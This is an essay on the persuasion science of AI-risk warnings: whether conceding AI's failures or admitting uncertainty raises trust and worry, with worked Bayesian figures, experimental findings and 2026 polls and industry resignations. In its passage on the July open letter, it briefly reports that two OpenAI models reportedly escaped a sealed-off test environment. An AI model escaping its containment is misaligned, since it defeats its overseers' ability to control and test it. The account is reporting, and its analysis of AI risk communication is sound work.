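How much a listener's belief should change depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a listener thinks AI would have a 30% chance of failing in the way the speaker admits if the risk were high, and a 50% chance if it were low. The ratio is 30/50, or 0.6. Because this is below 1, the failure is evidence against high risk.

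After the warning with a concession, the odds of high risk were 92 to 144. By Bayes' rule, we multiply those odds by this ratio, 0.6, which gives about 55 to 144, or a probability of about 28%. The concession made the listener trust the speaker more but also gave him a reason to worry less, so his estimate is back where a bare warning would have left it.

The break-even ratio is the one at which these effects exactly cancel:

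(190/480) / (92/144) ≈ 0.62

A concession leaves the listener more worried than the bare warning would only if its ratio is above the break-even point of 0.62. If he would have noticed the lack of any concession, the bare warning would have left him at 23%. The break-even ratio then falls to about 0.46, so the speaker can admit more without leaving him less worried than the bare warning would.

Conceding what the audience already knows therefore has the smallest downside. It also helps most, because a listener can notice that a speaker left out a failure only if he has heard of it. For a listener who knows of the failure, the figure is 39% with the concession and 23% without it. For one who doesn't, it is about 28% either way.

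Conceding mistakes that listeners have seen AI make may also help simply because they can confirm the speaker is right. According to *Whom to trust?*, a paper on how people borrow answers from others in a memory task, the most direct way to judge a source is to check its claims against what one already knows.

Experiments on climate news suggest that presenting the opposing side can also weaken a warning. Northwestern University (2022) describes three experiments in which people read two positions on climate change presented as equally valid, although only one had scientific agreement behind it. They tended to give lower estimates of the scientific consensus and seemed less likely to think climate change was worth worrying about. One of the researchers, the psychologist David Rapp, thinks people sometimes choose whichever position is more soothing. These texts gave the opposing side much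 more room than a single concession does, but a listener looking for comfort might treat a one-sentence concession the same way.

A good reply makes an admitted failure less damaging by changing what it implies. Bhui and Gershman (2020), in *Paradoxical Effects of Persuasive Messages*, studied this using a 1962 slogan in which the car rental company Avis admitted that it was second to Hertz: "We're No. 2—that means we try harder." Second place normally suggests worse service. But if the leader owes its position to a bigger advertising budget, second place is weaker evidence of worse service. Psychologists call this "explaining away".

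The researchers described a similar market to Americans recruited online and analysed answers from 1,711 of them. Some read that the richer company could advertise more, and others that both companies advertised about equally. The slogan's admission worked better in the first group, who had another explanation for the company's rank. The share of people it made more likely to choose the second-place company was 10 percentage points higher in that group than in the other.

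A speaker can offer such an explanation for an AI failure if a true one exists. She might be able to say that systems fail at long projects mainly because they lose track of earlier work, and that developers are making progress on that. If this raised the listener's likelihood ratio from 0.6 to 0.8, his estimate would be about 34% instead of 28%.

A vague reply may weaken a speaker's case. Bhui and Gershman discuss the "faint praise" effect, in which weak evidence in favour of something lowers people's opinion of it. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2013) explained this as a reasonable inference that an informed source would have given better evidence if she had it. A listener who hears only that "experts expect improvement" may conclude that the speaker has no better answer.

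### When alarmists learn to concede

A concession is informative only because calibrated speakers and alarmists make it at different rates. If alarmists learn that it wins trust, they can start making it too. The table shows how the listener's estimate changes if calibrated speakers still concede 80% of the time and the alarmists' rate rises toward that level.

| How often alarmists concede | Concession he already knew | Missing concession he notices | Concession that is news (ratio 0.6) |
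|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 39% | 23% | 28% |
| 50% | 32% | 24% | 22% |
| 80% | 28% | 28% | 19% |

In the last row, a concession is no evidence of the speaker's character, and leaving it out doesn't count against the speaker. But the content of the concession still matters. If it is new to the listener, the listener ends up at 19%, slightly less worried than before hearing the warning.

Listeners should give a speaker more credit for a concession that could hurt her case. An alarmist who wants to cause as much alarm as possible has a reason to leave out facts that might calm the audience, but she loses nothing by admitting that chatbots make mistakes when the audience already knows it. This may be why the trivial concessions in the follow-up described by the British Psychological Society had no effect.

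Detail may make an admission harder to imitate, since a speaker has to know something about AI to describe precisely where a system fails. But others can repeat the description once she has published it. And as more speakers follow the advice to concede limitations in order to be believed, listeners have less reason to believe them for it.

Some alarmists may never learn to make concessions, because they sincerely see nothing on the other side and won't concede points they haven't noticed. A concession would then still help a listener recognise bias, even if dishonest speakers had learned to make concessions too.

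### Is it honest to concede for effect?

One view is that the speaker's motive hardly matters, because she owes her audience the admission anyway. In *The One-Sidedness Fallacy*, the philosopher Peter Suber calls it a fallacy to argue for a thesis without considering the reasons against it. He points out that it is easy to find something to say for virtually any thesis. A listener who hears only one side therefore can't tell a strong case from a weak one. If AI's failures bear on how dangerous it is, people deciding what to do about AI should hear about those failures. A true admission is just as useful to them if the speaker also hoped to look fair.

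*The most persuasive writing neutrally surveys both sides of an argument*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes both a practical and an ethical case for presenting both sides. It argues that many people read a post without the comments, so they get a biased view if only the comments contain the counterarguments. An update to the post notes that most of the disagreement was about whether one-sided posts are more persuasive. Even if they are, the risk of giving readers a biased view would still be a reason to include the other side.

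The case against making concessions to gain credibility is that a speaker can mislead people by choosing which truths to admit. Suppose she knows of two AI failures. Her audience has heard of one but not the other, which has a likelihood ratio of 0.6. If she admits only the familiar one, a listener's estimate in the model moves to 39%. If she admits both, it moves to 28%. Everything she said in the first case was true, but his estimate is 11 percentage points higher than it would be if he knew what she knows. He trusted her because he thought she reported unwelcome facts, but she withheld one that would have lowered his estimate.

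A speaker can also mislead by conceding too much. The climate texts that Northwestern University describes gave a poorly supported position the same weight as a well-supported one. Someone warning about AI would do something similar if, to seem balanced, she dwelt on a minor AI failure and left her audience thinking the evidence was more evenly divided than she believes it is.

The objection is to how a speaker selects facts, not to her wish to persuade. She can choose the wording and position of a concession for effect without hiding anything, but if she chooses which facts to disclose that way, she doesn't deserve the trust she gains. A short warning has to leave most things out, but a fair one would include the fact most likely to change a reasonable listener's mind. Often he won't have heard that fact before, and conceding something new to him weakens her case most.

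## Does it matter who makes the admission?

Listeners usually know what a speaker stands to gain, and they tend to believe a statement more when it goes against her interest. The same admission can therefore be more credible from one speaker than from another. But the added credibility applies to the admission itself. When a campaigner against dangerous AI says that today's systems fail, listeners have good reason to believe it, but they may not become any more worried.

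### The criminal who wanted stricter courts

*On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, reports the best-known early test. Students read a newspaper interview about how powerful and how strict the courts should be. The speaker was described to some as a respected public official and to others as a convicted criminal. Each man argued for stricter courts in one version and more lenient courts in another.

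When Napolitano asked for leniency, which would have benefited him, the students' opinions moved slightly the other way. When he asked for stricter courts, he was as persuasive as the official. The students had no reason to think him honest in general, but they could see no selfish motive for this request. A speaker with a poor reputation can apparently still persuade people when he argues against his own interests.

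In *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978), Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken distinguished two reasons for expecting a slanted message. A speaker's background may have skewed what he believes (knowledge bias), or his audience may tempt him to say what he doesn't believe (reporting bias). Wallace and colleagues later drew a similar distinction between biased and dishonest sources.

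Students all read the same speech, in which a political candidate attacked a company for polluting a river. Some learned that the candidate had a business background or was addressing the company's supporters, and others that he was an environmentalist or was addressing environmentalists. Students found the speech more persuasive, and the candidate less biased, when his background or audience had led them to expect the opposite view.

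Later experiments on political misinformation support the same conclusion, though they involve a party's interest rather than a personal one. In *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (2017), Adam Berinsky tested corrections to the false rumour that President Obama's health reform would create "death panels" to decide who deserved care. The most effective correction came from a Republican, whose party opposed the reform. In *Correcting Misinformation About Climate Change* (2018), Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs also found that corrections about the scientific consensus worked best when they came from Republicans.

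However, surprise can make a weak argument less persuasive. Richard Petty and colleagues found in *Individual versus Group Interest Violation* (2001) that people examine a message more carefully when its author argues against his own or his group's interest. This scrutiny helps the message only if its argument is strong.

In all these experiments, the speaker's whole message went against his apparent interest. A concession is usually one sentence in a message that otherwise serves the speaker's interest, so its effect is probably smaller. O'Keefe found that unanswered concessions outside advertising don't reliably raise credibility, which fits that guess.

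### Campaigners, companies, academics and sceptics

Listeners can correct for a bias if they know its direction. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) defined a source's bias as the difference people expect between what the source reports and the truth. They asked people to judge the value of used cars from estimates by friends of the buyer or the seller. An estimate counts for more when it goes against the source's side, so a car is probably worth a lot if the buyer's friend says it is.

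Suppose a reader expects campaigners to overstate the danger from AI by 20 points on a 100-point scale, and sceptics to understate it by 20. If a campaigner and a sceptic both rate the danger at 40, the reader will take the campaigner's figure to mean 20 and the sceptic's to mean 60.

The table applies this reasoning to four kinds of speaker. The last column covers only what the admission implies about AI and excludes any trust the speaker gains. The whole table is inferred from the experiments on courts, rivers, rumours and cars.

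| Speaker | Bias a listener may suspect | Admission against that bias | Direct effect on worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigner | Overstates the danger | AI systems fail at long projects | Less worry |
| Academic | Little, unless her career depends on the danger | AI systems fail at long projects | Less worry |
| AI company, suspected of overselling | Overstates what its products can do | Its systems fail at long projects | Less worry |
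| AI company, suspected of hiding risks | Plays down the danger | Its systems could be dangerous | More worry |
| Sceptic | Plays down the danger | Some of the danger is real | More worry |

Napolitano's unexpected statement was also the conclusion he wanted people to accept. A campaigner's admission, by contrast, supports the other side, so it helps her only if it makes listeners trust the rest of her message more. Admitting a failure that people already know about may not earn her much trust, because she gives up little by admitting it. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 for *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*. About 74% agreed that AI might be wrong even when it gives a definitive answer, and 53% said they had seen it give a wrong answer that sounded real.

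An academic has less to gain from an admission if listeners already expect her to be balanced. But if she has spent her career warning about AI, listeners may see her more as a campaigner and judge her admissions as they would a campaigner's.

A sceptic's concession that AI is risky should raise worry more than a campaigner's concession that AI has limitations. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who in 2025 introduced a bill to let AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules, is a rough example. In September 2026 he called the risk from advanced AI "scary as hell", as Lichtenberg reported in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). Listeners should learn more from this than from a similar remark by Bernie Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligence. Someone warning about AI might therefore do better to quote a sceptic's admission than to concede AI's limitations herself,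 provided the quotation fairly represents what the sceptic thinks.

### Whom people trust about AI

Polls suggest that academics start with more public trust than company leaders do. In the first half of 2026, the media-analysis firm CARMA surveyed 6,300 people in 19 countries. Sanchis (2026), in *Perceptions of AI*, reports that academics were the most trusted source of information on AI. Chief executives were among the least trusted, although they made up almost half of the commentators in the news coverage CARMA analysed.

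Academics in that coverage also took a more balanced and often critical tone. This fits the idea that balance earns trust, but people may trust academics simply because they are experts with nothing to sell.

Americans gave similar answers about AI safety in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The sources they trusted included researchers at universities and non-profits, though one in five people trusted nobody. Non-profit researchers are the group closest to campaigners, but a person may trust a non-profit's technical work and still expect it to exaggerate in its campaigns.

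Distrust of company leaders does not stop people from worrying about AI. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 30 September 2026) found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Those figures add up to 147%, so at least 47% of respondents held both views.

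These people might have got their concern from other sources, or from what they have seen AI do. Distrust may also be one reason they worry, since a dangerous technology is more frightening when untrustworthy people control it. If so, a company that earned more trust by admitting its products' flaws could leave the public less worried, because people would think its systems weaker and its leaders more responsible.

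### Are company warnings marketing?

A listener who wants to correct for a company's bias has to know whether that bias leads it to overstate or understate the risk. A warning that AI could be catastrophically dangerous may frighten customers and invite regulation, but it also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful.

The journalist Brian Merchant argued in a 2023 *Los Angeles Times* column, *Afraid of AI? The startups selling it want you to be*, that apocalyptic talk from companies such as OpenAI helps sell their products, because businesses that believe AI is about to transform the world will pay to avoid being left behind. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was using fear to obtain rules that would hamper its competitors.

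Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "This is not a marketing stunt", according to Williamson (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*. The news site Harici reported that he ruled out marketing because executives and senior researchers are cautious in public but express the same fears in private. If the warnings were only advertising, one would expect these people to sound alarmed in public and calm in private.

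Outsiders have to take Coxon's word for what people say in private. Even if he is right, he shows only that the warnings are sincere, and sincere people can be mistaken. He answers Merchant's suspicion about motives better than he answers the objection that AI researchers have talked one another into an exaggerated fear.

A company's commercial motive is a reason to discount its warning, but not to conclude that the danger is unreal. Some people with no product to sell give similar warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks.

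It can be hard to tell whether a warning serves a company's interest. Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon. In The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He also says Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), his post came weeks before Anthropic was expected to sell shares to the public, and many people saw it as either a terrible communications mistake or calculated fear marketing.

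Those explanations make opposite assumptions about Anthropic's interest. If the post was a mistake, it hurt the company, and the experiments suggest that people should find it more believable. If it was marketing, it helped the company, and people should discount it. The extinction estimate could advertise the power of Anthropic's technology. The lack of a plan is harder to explain as marketing, since investors would presumably prefer a company that knows how to control its products.

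A concession about current systems could help a company with this problem. Admitting that its models can't yet finish long projects reliably is poor advertising, so a warning that includes this admission sounds less like a sales pitch. This too is an inference, and the benefit may be small, because a company that describes today's products as limited but future ones as powerful enough to escape human control is still making an attractive promise to some investors.

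### Speakers who gave up their jobs

An employee who resigns gives up more to show that a warning is not marketing. Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, so he was criticising work he had helped to do. He said that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives".

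Coxon's case resembles the experiments on speaking against interest, since he gave up a job at a leading company to accuse his employers. But leaving can make people suspect new motives, such as a grievance or a wish for attention. His case also shows little about admitting that AI is weak, because it involved an accusation.

Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg compares this with 6.1 million for a similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, and about 1 million for one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. All three had given up their jobs, so that alone can't explain why Coxon reached so many more people. Hubinger's support and the growing opposition to data centres may have helped.

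Lichtenberg also warns that reach is not evidence of credibility. He cites the "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread both true and false warnings. People also share posts they find absurd or infuriating, so a count of views does not show how many readers believed the warning.

Polls come closer to measuring belief, but none of the available ones isolates the effect of Coxon's resignation. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), published by The Express Tribune eight days after his post, reported that about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken before the post, in late May and early June, in which 27% thought it likely that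 humanity would go extinct because of AI. The gap between those figures does not show that belief rose, because someone can see a moderate risk of extinction and still think it unlikely.

Quinnipiac repeated one question, on whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September, 53% of Americans thought it would, little changed from March. So the resignation did not noticeably worsen people's general view of AI, though this question would not detect a change in fears about extinction. Those fears may have grown before Coxon spoke. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about that outcome rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

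Coxon's post was one of at least two warnings from inside the industry that summer. In July, Lichtenberg notes, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. The letter came after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped a sealed-off test environment. If fear of extinction did rise between the spring and September, the polls could not show how much of the rise was due to the escape, the letter or Coxon's post.

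Even a listener who completely trusts someone like Coxon may not know how to act on the warning. Forlini (2026), who covers AI for *Fortune*, complained that such posts leave the public anxious and unsure what to do next. A speaker's sacrifice can show that she is sincere, but she still has to explain what she wants people to support.

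## Does admitting uncertainty cost a speaker trust?

Even a speaker everyone believes is sincere doesn't know when dangerous AI will arrive or how likely it is to cause a disaster. In most experiments, speakers who admitted uncertainty lost little or no trust, especially if they expressed it in numbers. Those who expressed it vaguely lost slightly more. Some speakers who were open about doubts and drawbacks gained trust but won less support for their recommendations.

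### Ranges and vague doubt

The clearest comparison of figures with vague doubt comes from five experiments with 5,780 people by van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global temperature. The unemployment text put the number of people out of work at 1,484,000. Some readers saw nothing else. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated their trust from 1 to 7, with these averages across the three topics:

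| Text | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Number alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number with vague doubt | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The differences between the first two rows could be due to chance. Expressing uncertainty vaguely lowered trust in the number by d = 0.75 and in the writers by d = 0.28.

When van der Bles and colleagues pooled their four online experiments, they found that vague statements of uncertainty lowered trust in the source by d = 0.21, while numerical ranges made almost no difference (d = 0.03). Trust in the number itself fell by 0.55 with vague statements and by 0.15 with ranges. In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of a live article on the BBC News website saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% with or without a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. The range did not detectably change their trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

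Scimex's *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics* summarises a later study on Covid-19 statistics that involved more than 10,000 people in 12 countries. Again, giving a range slightly lowered trust in the numbers but not in their source, while expressing uncertainty vaguely lowered trust in both.

Vague statements of uncertainty may reduce trust more than numerical ranges partly because readers imagine more uncertainty than there is, rather than because they dislike vague language. The unemployment range shows that the estimate is unlikely to be off by more than about 5%, whereas "somewhat higher or lower" leaves readers to guess. In the first experiment, readers judged the number more uncertain after the vague sentence than after the range (d = 0.79).

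The third experiment suggests keeping a best estimate alongside the range. It used a news report that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. Readers who saw both the estimate and the range trusted the figure about as much as readers who saw only the estimate, but those who saw only the range trusted it less (d ≈ 0.35). None of the seven ways of expressing uncertainty in that experiment reliably lowered trust in the civil servants behind the figures.

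However, an average near zero can hide opposite reactions. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes earlier research on environmental health risks in which between 25% and 49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

AI Impacts, a group that studies when advanced AI might arrive, concluded in its *Paper Summary* that expressing uncertainty in numbers to the public is "fine". That may be right, but most of these experiments concerned quantities that had already been measured, and people may react differently to uncertainty about the future. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, the paper on the 12-country study, cites earlier research on forecasts of Covid-19 deaths, in which people who saw a range expressed less trust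 in scientists in general than people who saw a single number.

### Unsure speakers and uncertain forecasts

People often take confidence as a sign of knowledge, a habit psychologists call the confidence heuristic. Paul Price and Eric Stone (2004) found that people preferred an overconfident financial adviser to one whose confidence matched how often he was right. The habit makes some sense because people who know a subject well usually have more reason to be confident, but people who know little about it can sound confident too.

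Listeners trust a confident speaker less once they discover that the confidence was misplaced. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues asked people to judge the credibility of witnesses. An error hurt a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about that part of the testimony. A witness who had made the same error with less confidence could then seem more credible.

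Nobody can check a forecast about 2035 until then, whereas a lawyer can expose a witness's error within minutes, so an overconfident forecaster may be trusted for years without deserving it. Tenney and colleagues also found, in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (2019), that people who had only looked and sounded confident kept their advantage even after others learned how badly they had performed, while people who had put their overconfidence into words lost it. A forecaster who seems confident but makes no definite claims may therefore never lose trust for being wrong.

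In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) tested separately how people respond to an adviser's lack of confidence and to uncertainty in the advice itself. In 11 studies with 4,806 people, participants received advice about an uncertain event, such as the result of a sports match, before making their own forecast. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a range, a numerical probability, or a judgement that one outcome was more likely than another.

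According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, the one exception was that people disliked it when a confident-sounding adviser added "probably". When choosing between two advisers, most people leaned toward the one whose advice allowed for uncertainty. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later put intervals around advisers' estimates. In all but one of the studies they describe, people were then more likely to adopt the adviser's forecast in place of their own, though some of these increases were too small to rule out chance.

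This is encouraging for people who warn about AI, because "I put the chance of disaster at 10%" expresses uncertainty without sounding unsure. However, people know that sports results are hard to predict, so an adviser who claims certainty about them looks foolish. Some studies favour precise forecasts and others favour ranges, and Rude (2023) asks whether the difference depends on how people see the uncertainty. If so, a listener who thinks AI companies know what is coming might find a wide range evasive, while one who thinks nobody could know might find it honest.

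Scientists may also be freer to admit ignorance than sports tipsters are. According to the preregistration for *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists* (2026), Koetke and colleagues (2024) found that people trusted a fictitious virologist and a fictitious climate scientist more when the scientists acknowledged the limits of their knowledge. A scientist who can say exactly what she doesn't know shows some command of the subject, unlike a speaker who only says "I'm not sure, but".

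### A forecast of rising seas

Climate projections are more like AI warnings than unemployment figures are, because most of the harm they describe is still to come. In a 2013 study published in 2019, Lauren Howe and colleagues showed a representative sample of 1,174 American adults different versions of a sea level forecast. One version said only that scientists expect global warming to raise the oceans by about 4 feet over the next 100 years. Another added a worst case of 7 feet, and a third added both the worst case and a best case of 1 foot.

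*Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (Stanford News, 2019) reports that giving people the full range of predicted sea level rise, rather than a single estimate, raised the share with high trust in scientists by 7.9 percentage points. According to Howe's own account, *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, the range also made people see sea level rise as a more serious problem. In this case, admitting uncertainty raised both trust and concern, which is what someone who wants to warn people would hope for.

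Half of the respondents also read that storm surges could make the damage worse in unpredictable ways. When respondents read this warning after the full range, the share with high trust fell to 4.9 percentage points below the level for the single estimate. Howe and colleagues concluded that scientists can safely admit uncertainty within known limits, but risk losing trust if they add that nobody can measure the full consequences.

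The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the extra passage did more than admit ignorance. As Giesbrecht quotes it in *Striking the Right Degree of Uncertainty for Communicating Global Warming Impacts*, the passage also described seas surging "as high as 20 feet" and suddenly flooding cities. Readers may have found this alarmist, or wondered how it fitted with a worst case of 7 feet. Giesbrecht also reports that the passage made no difference when it followed the single estimate or the worst case alone. If people distrusted scientists just for admitting that something is unknowable, the passage should have had a negative effect in those cases too.

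The groups were also fairly small. If they were equal in size, each had about 200 people, and a simple comparison between two of them could have a margin of error of nearly 10 points. The gain of 7.9 points and the loss of 4.9 could therefore both be due to chance. The gap of nearly 13 points between the full range with and without the storm passage is harder to attribute to chance.

### Gaining trust while losing support

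Openness about drawbacks can make people trust a speaker more but follow her advice less. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with more than 13,000 people, half Danish and half American. Some participants read vague, reassuring messages about a vaccine. Others read messages that openly described its good or bad features. Learning about the bad features made people less willing to accept the vaccine but raised their trust in the health authorities.

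Vague reassurance did not increase acceptance, and it led to lower trust and more belief in conspiracy theories. A health authority whose vaccine had real drawbacks could therefore give up trust later for more acceptance now only by withholding those drawbacks, and being vague about them didn't work.

In *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (2022), Kerr, Schneider and colleagues at the University of Cambridge compared texts written to persuade with balanced texts written to inform. The balanced texts gave risks as well as benefits, described the quality of the evidence, put figures on uncertainties and corrected likely misunderstandings. In the first experiment, 1,959 British adults who had not yet had a Covid-19 vaccine read either a persuasive or a balanced text about it. The two groups trusted their texts about equally, at 5.28 out of 7 for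 the persuasive text and 5.39 for the balanced one, and were equally willing to be vaccinated.

Trust depended on prior attitudes, though. People who were sceptical or neutral about the vaccines trusted the balanced text more. Only the most enthusiastic, about 14% of the sample, trusted the persuasive text slightly more.

In the second experiment, 1,034 people read about plans for a nuclear power station. Those who read the balanced text trusted its information more than those who read the persuasive text (4.92 against 4.70), and trusted its producers more (4.63 against 4.35). Both differences were about d = 0.2, and sceptics again accounted for most of them. Yet people who read the persuasive text supported the power station more, whatever they had thought of nuclear power beforehand. Kerr and colleagues had no group that read nothing, so they could not tell whether the persuasive text had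 raised support or the balanced one had lowered it.

Sceptics of nuclear power found the balanced text fairer, but it did not persuade more of them. This fits poorly with the theory that two-sided messages work well on opponents, although the text was not meant to persuade. A text that admitted the same drawbacks and then argued that the power station was still worth building might have persuaded more sceptics, since concessions are more persuasive on average when the message answers them.

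Doubt about a vaccine or a nuclear power station is a reason not to go ahead, but doubt about whether AI is dangerous can be a reason either for caution, since the danger might be worse than expected, or to relax. The vaccine and nuclear experiments are therefore better evidence of how admitting uncertainty affects trust in someone speaking about AI than of how it affects worry about AI.

In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) found that, on both topics they studied, the better evidence fitted people's existing beliefs, the more an admission of uncertainty reduced their trust in it. When the evidence went against their beliefs, uncertainty made it more acceptable. An audience already alarmed about AI might therefore trust a speaker less for admitting uncertainty, while a sceptical audience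 might trust her more. But these changes in trust seemed to be independent of any changes in people's beliefs.

### When the news gets worse

The benefits of admitting uncertainty may appear only later. In December 2020, Stedtnitz and colleagues told 2,165 people about a hypothetical Covid-19 vaccine, giving its safety and effectiveness with or without a confidence interval. At first, the interval did not reduce belief in the figures or willingness to have the vaccine. When the results were later worse than expected but still inside the interval, people who had seen the interval kept more of their confidence in the vaccine.

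Dries, McDowell and colleagues, in *When evidence changes*, similarly found that admitting uncertainty early helped protect trust in the communicator. Their 800 participants read a statement from a fictitious health authority that a new vaccine had no link to inflammation of the heart muscle. When new evidence overturned this, the authority lost less trust if it had admitted uncertainty at the start.

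Giving a range protects an AI forecaster's credibility only if the outcome falls inside it. A prediction of a breakthrough between 2028 and 2035 prepares listeners for one in 2034 but not in 2045. A range wide enough to cover almost any date would give them almost no information.

### What the reviews say, and what AI forecasts lack

On average, admitting uncertainty has close to no effect on trust. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, pooled 28 experiments and found no overall effect on trust in the source. The result was the same for the seven studies without major flaws in their methods. Individually, 23 of the 28 experiments had found no significant effect.

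Dries and colleagues also point out that the comparison texts differed across studies. Some expressed certainty, while others left the subject out. Most studies used invented communicators, so they provide little evidence of how people react to a campaigner or company they already distrust. An exploratory subgroup analysis found no condition that changed the effect. The evidence for giving figures rather than expressing vague doubt therefore comes mainly from the few experiments that compared the two directly.

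The effect may depend on the kind of uncertainty. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025) combined 43 articles in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*. Admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility very slightly, by d = 0.09, and had no reliable effect on attitudes. Reporting disagreement among experts made attitudes slightly less favourable, by d = 0.12. An earlier review, *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication*, found no positive effects from reporting disagreement and no negative effects from giving error ranges or probabilities.

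That is a problem for AI warnings, because AI forecasters lack the kind of agreed data used in most of these studies. Statisticians can calculate a range for unemployment from the size of their survey, and vaccine researchers can do the same from a trial, but there are no past AI takeovers to sample. When a forecaster says there is a 10% chance of disaster, the figure is largely her own judgement, and another expert may say 1% or 50%. Even if she gives a precise-looking range, the uncertainty she is describing may be much closer to expert disagreement than to a survey's margin of error.

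Listeners may trust experts less when they disagree. *Conflictive Uncertainty* reports an experiment in which people rated the credibility of sources on a medicine's effectiveness. The average rating was 49 when the sources' information was ambiguous and 38 when the sources contradicted each other (d = 0.50). Both ratings were higher when people knew the sources were doctors, but the gap was still 11 points. A speaker warning about AI could avoid some of this loss of credibility by merging rival forecasts into one wide range, but that would hide the experts' disagreement from her audience. It would be more honest to give her own range and say that some experts put the danger much higher or lower.

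### One AI forecast in three versions

A forecaster could express the same concern in three ways. The dates and odds here are invented. The first version gives a single date:

> AI systems will be able to do AI research without human help in 2030. Once they can, people could quickly lose control of them.

The second gives a range with reasons:

> My best guess is that AI systems will be able to do AI research without human help in 2030. There is a one-in-ten chance that it happens before 2028, because they already do much of the routine work. There is a one-in-five chance that it takes until after 2040, because they may stay bad at judging which results matter. Once AI systems can do this research alone, people could quickly lose control of them.

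The third admits ignorance:

> AI systems may one day be able to do AI research without human help. Nobody knows when, and it could happen next year or take decades. Once they can, people could quickly lose control of them.

Going by the 28 pooled experiments, listeners should at first trust a warning that names a single date, such as 2030, about as much as one that gives a range. Listeners who take confidence for knowledge might trust the single date more, and those who know how hard AI is to predict might trust it less. The single date would also harm the speaker most if 2030 passed uneventfully.

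The range has the best support. It includes a best estimate and gives odds without apology, as advisers did in the sports studies when they expressed uncertainty without losing favour. But it might not raise concern as the sea-level range did. Every outcome in that range was bad, since even the best case was a rise of 1 foot, whereas a listener who would rather not worry about AI can settle on "after 2040". The reason for that later date is also a concession about AI's limits, which may reassure him further if it is news to him. None of these experiments tested whether giving reasons for each end of a range helps.

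Saying "nobody knows" will probably reduce trust in the speaker a little and trust in the forecast more, since vague doubt in the unemployment experiments reduced trust in the numbers more than trust in the people who reported them. This prediction is uncertain because "nobody knows" is a claim about everyone's knowledge, whereas the disliked advisers admitted only their own doubts, and the storm-surge passage doesn't closely resemble either kind of statement.

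The range is also the only version that helps listeners decide how fast to act. It shows a government that needs a year to set up inspections of AI laboratories that, even if it started in December 2026, it would have about a one-in-ten chance of finishing too late. An official who heard only "2030" would think there was time to spare, and one who heard "nobody knows" could not tell whether there was.

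## What have experiments with AI warnings found?

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether admitting what AI cannot do makes a warning about AI more credible. A direct test would randomly assign people to read the same warning with or without a sentence about AI's current failures, then ask them about the speaker and the danger. The closest studies varied something else or compared groups without random assignment. Their results weakly suggest that unanswered objections make people less worried about AI, and that an article can frighten people more while seeming less believable.

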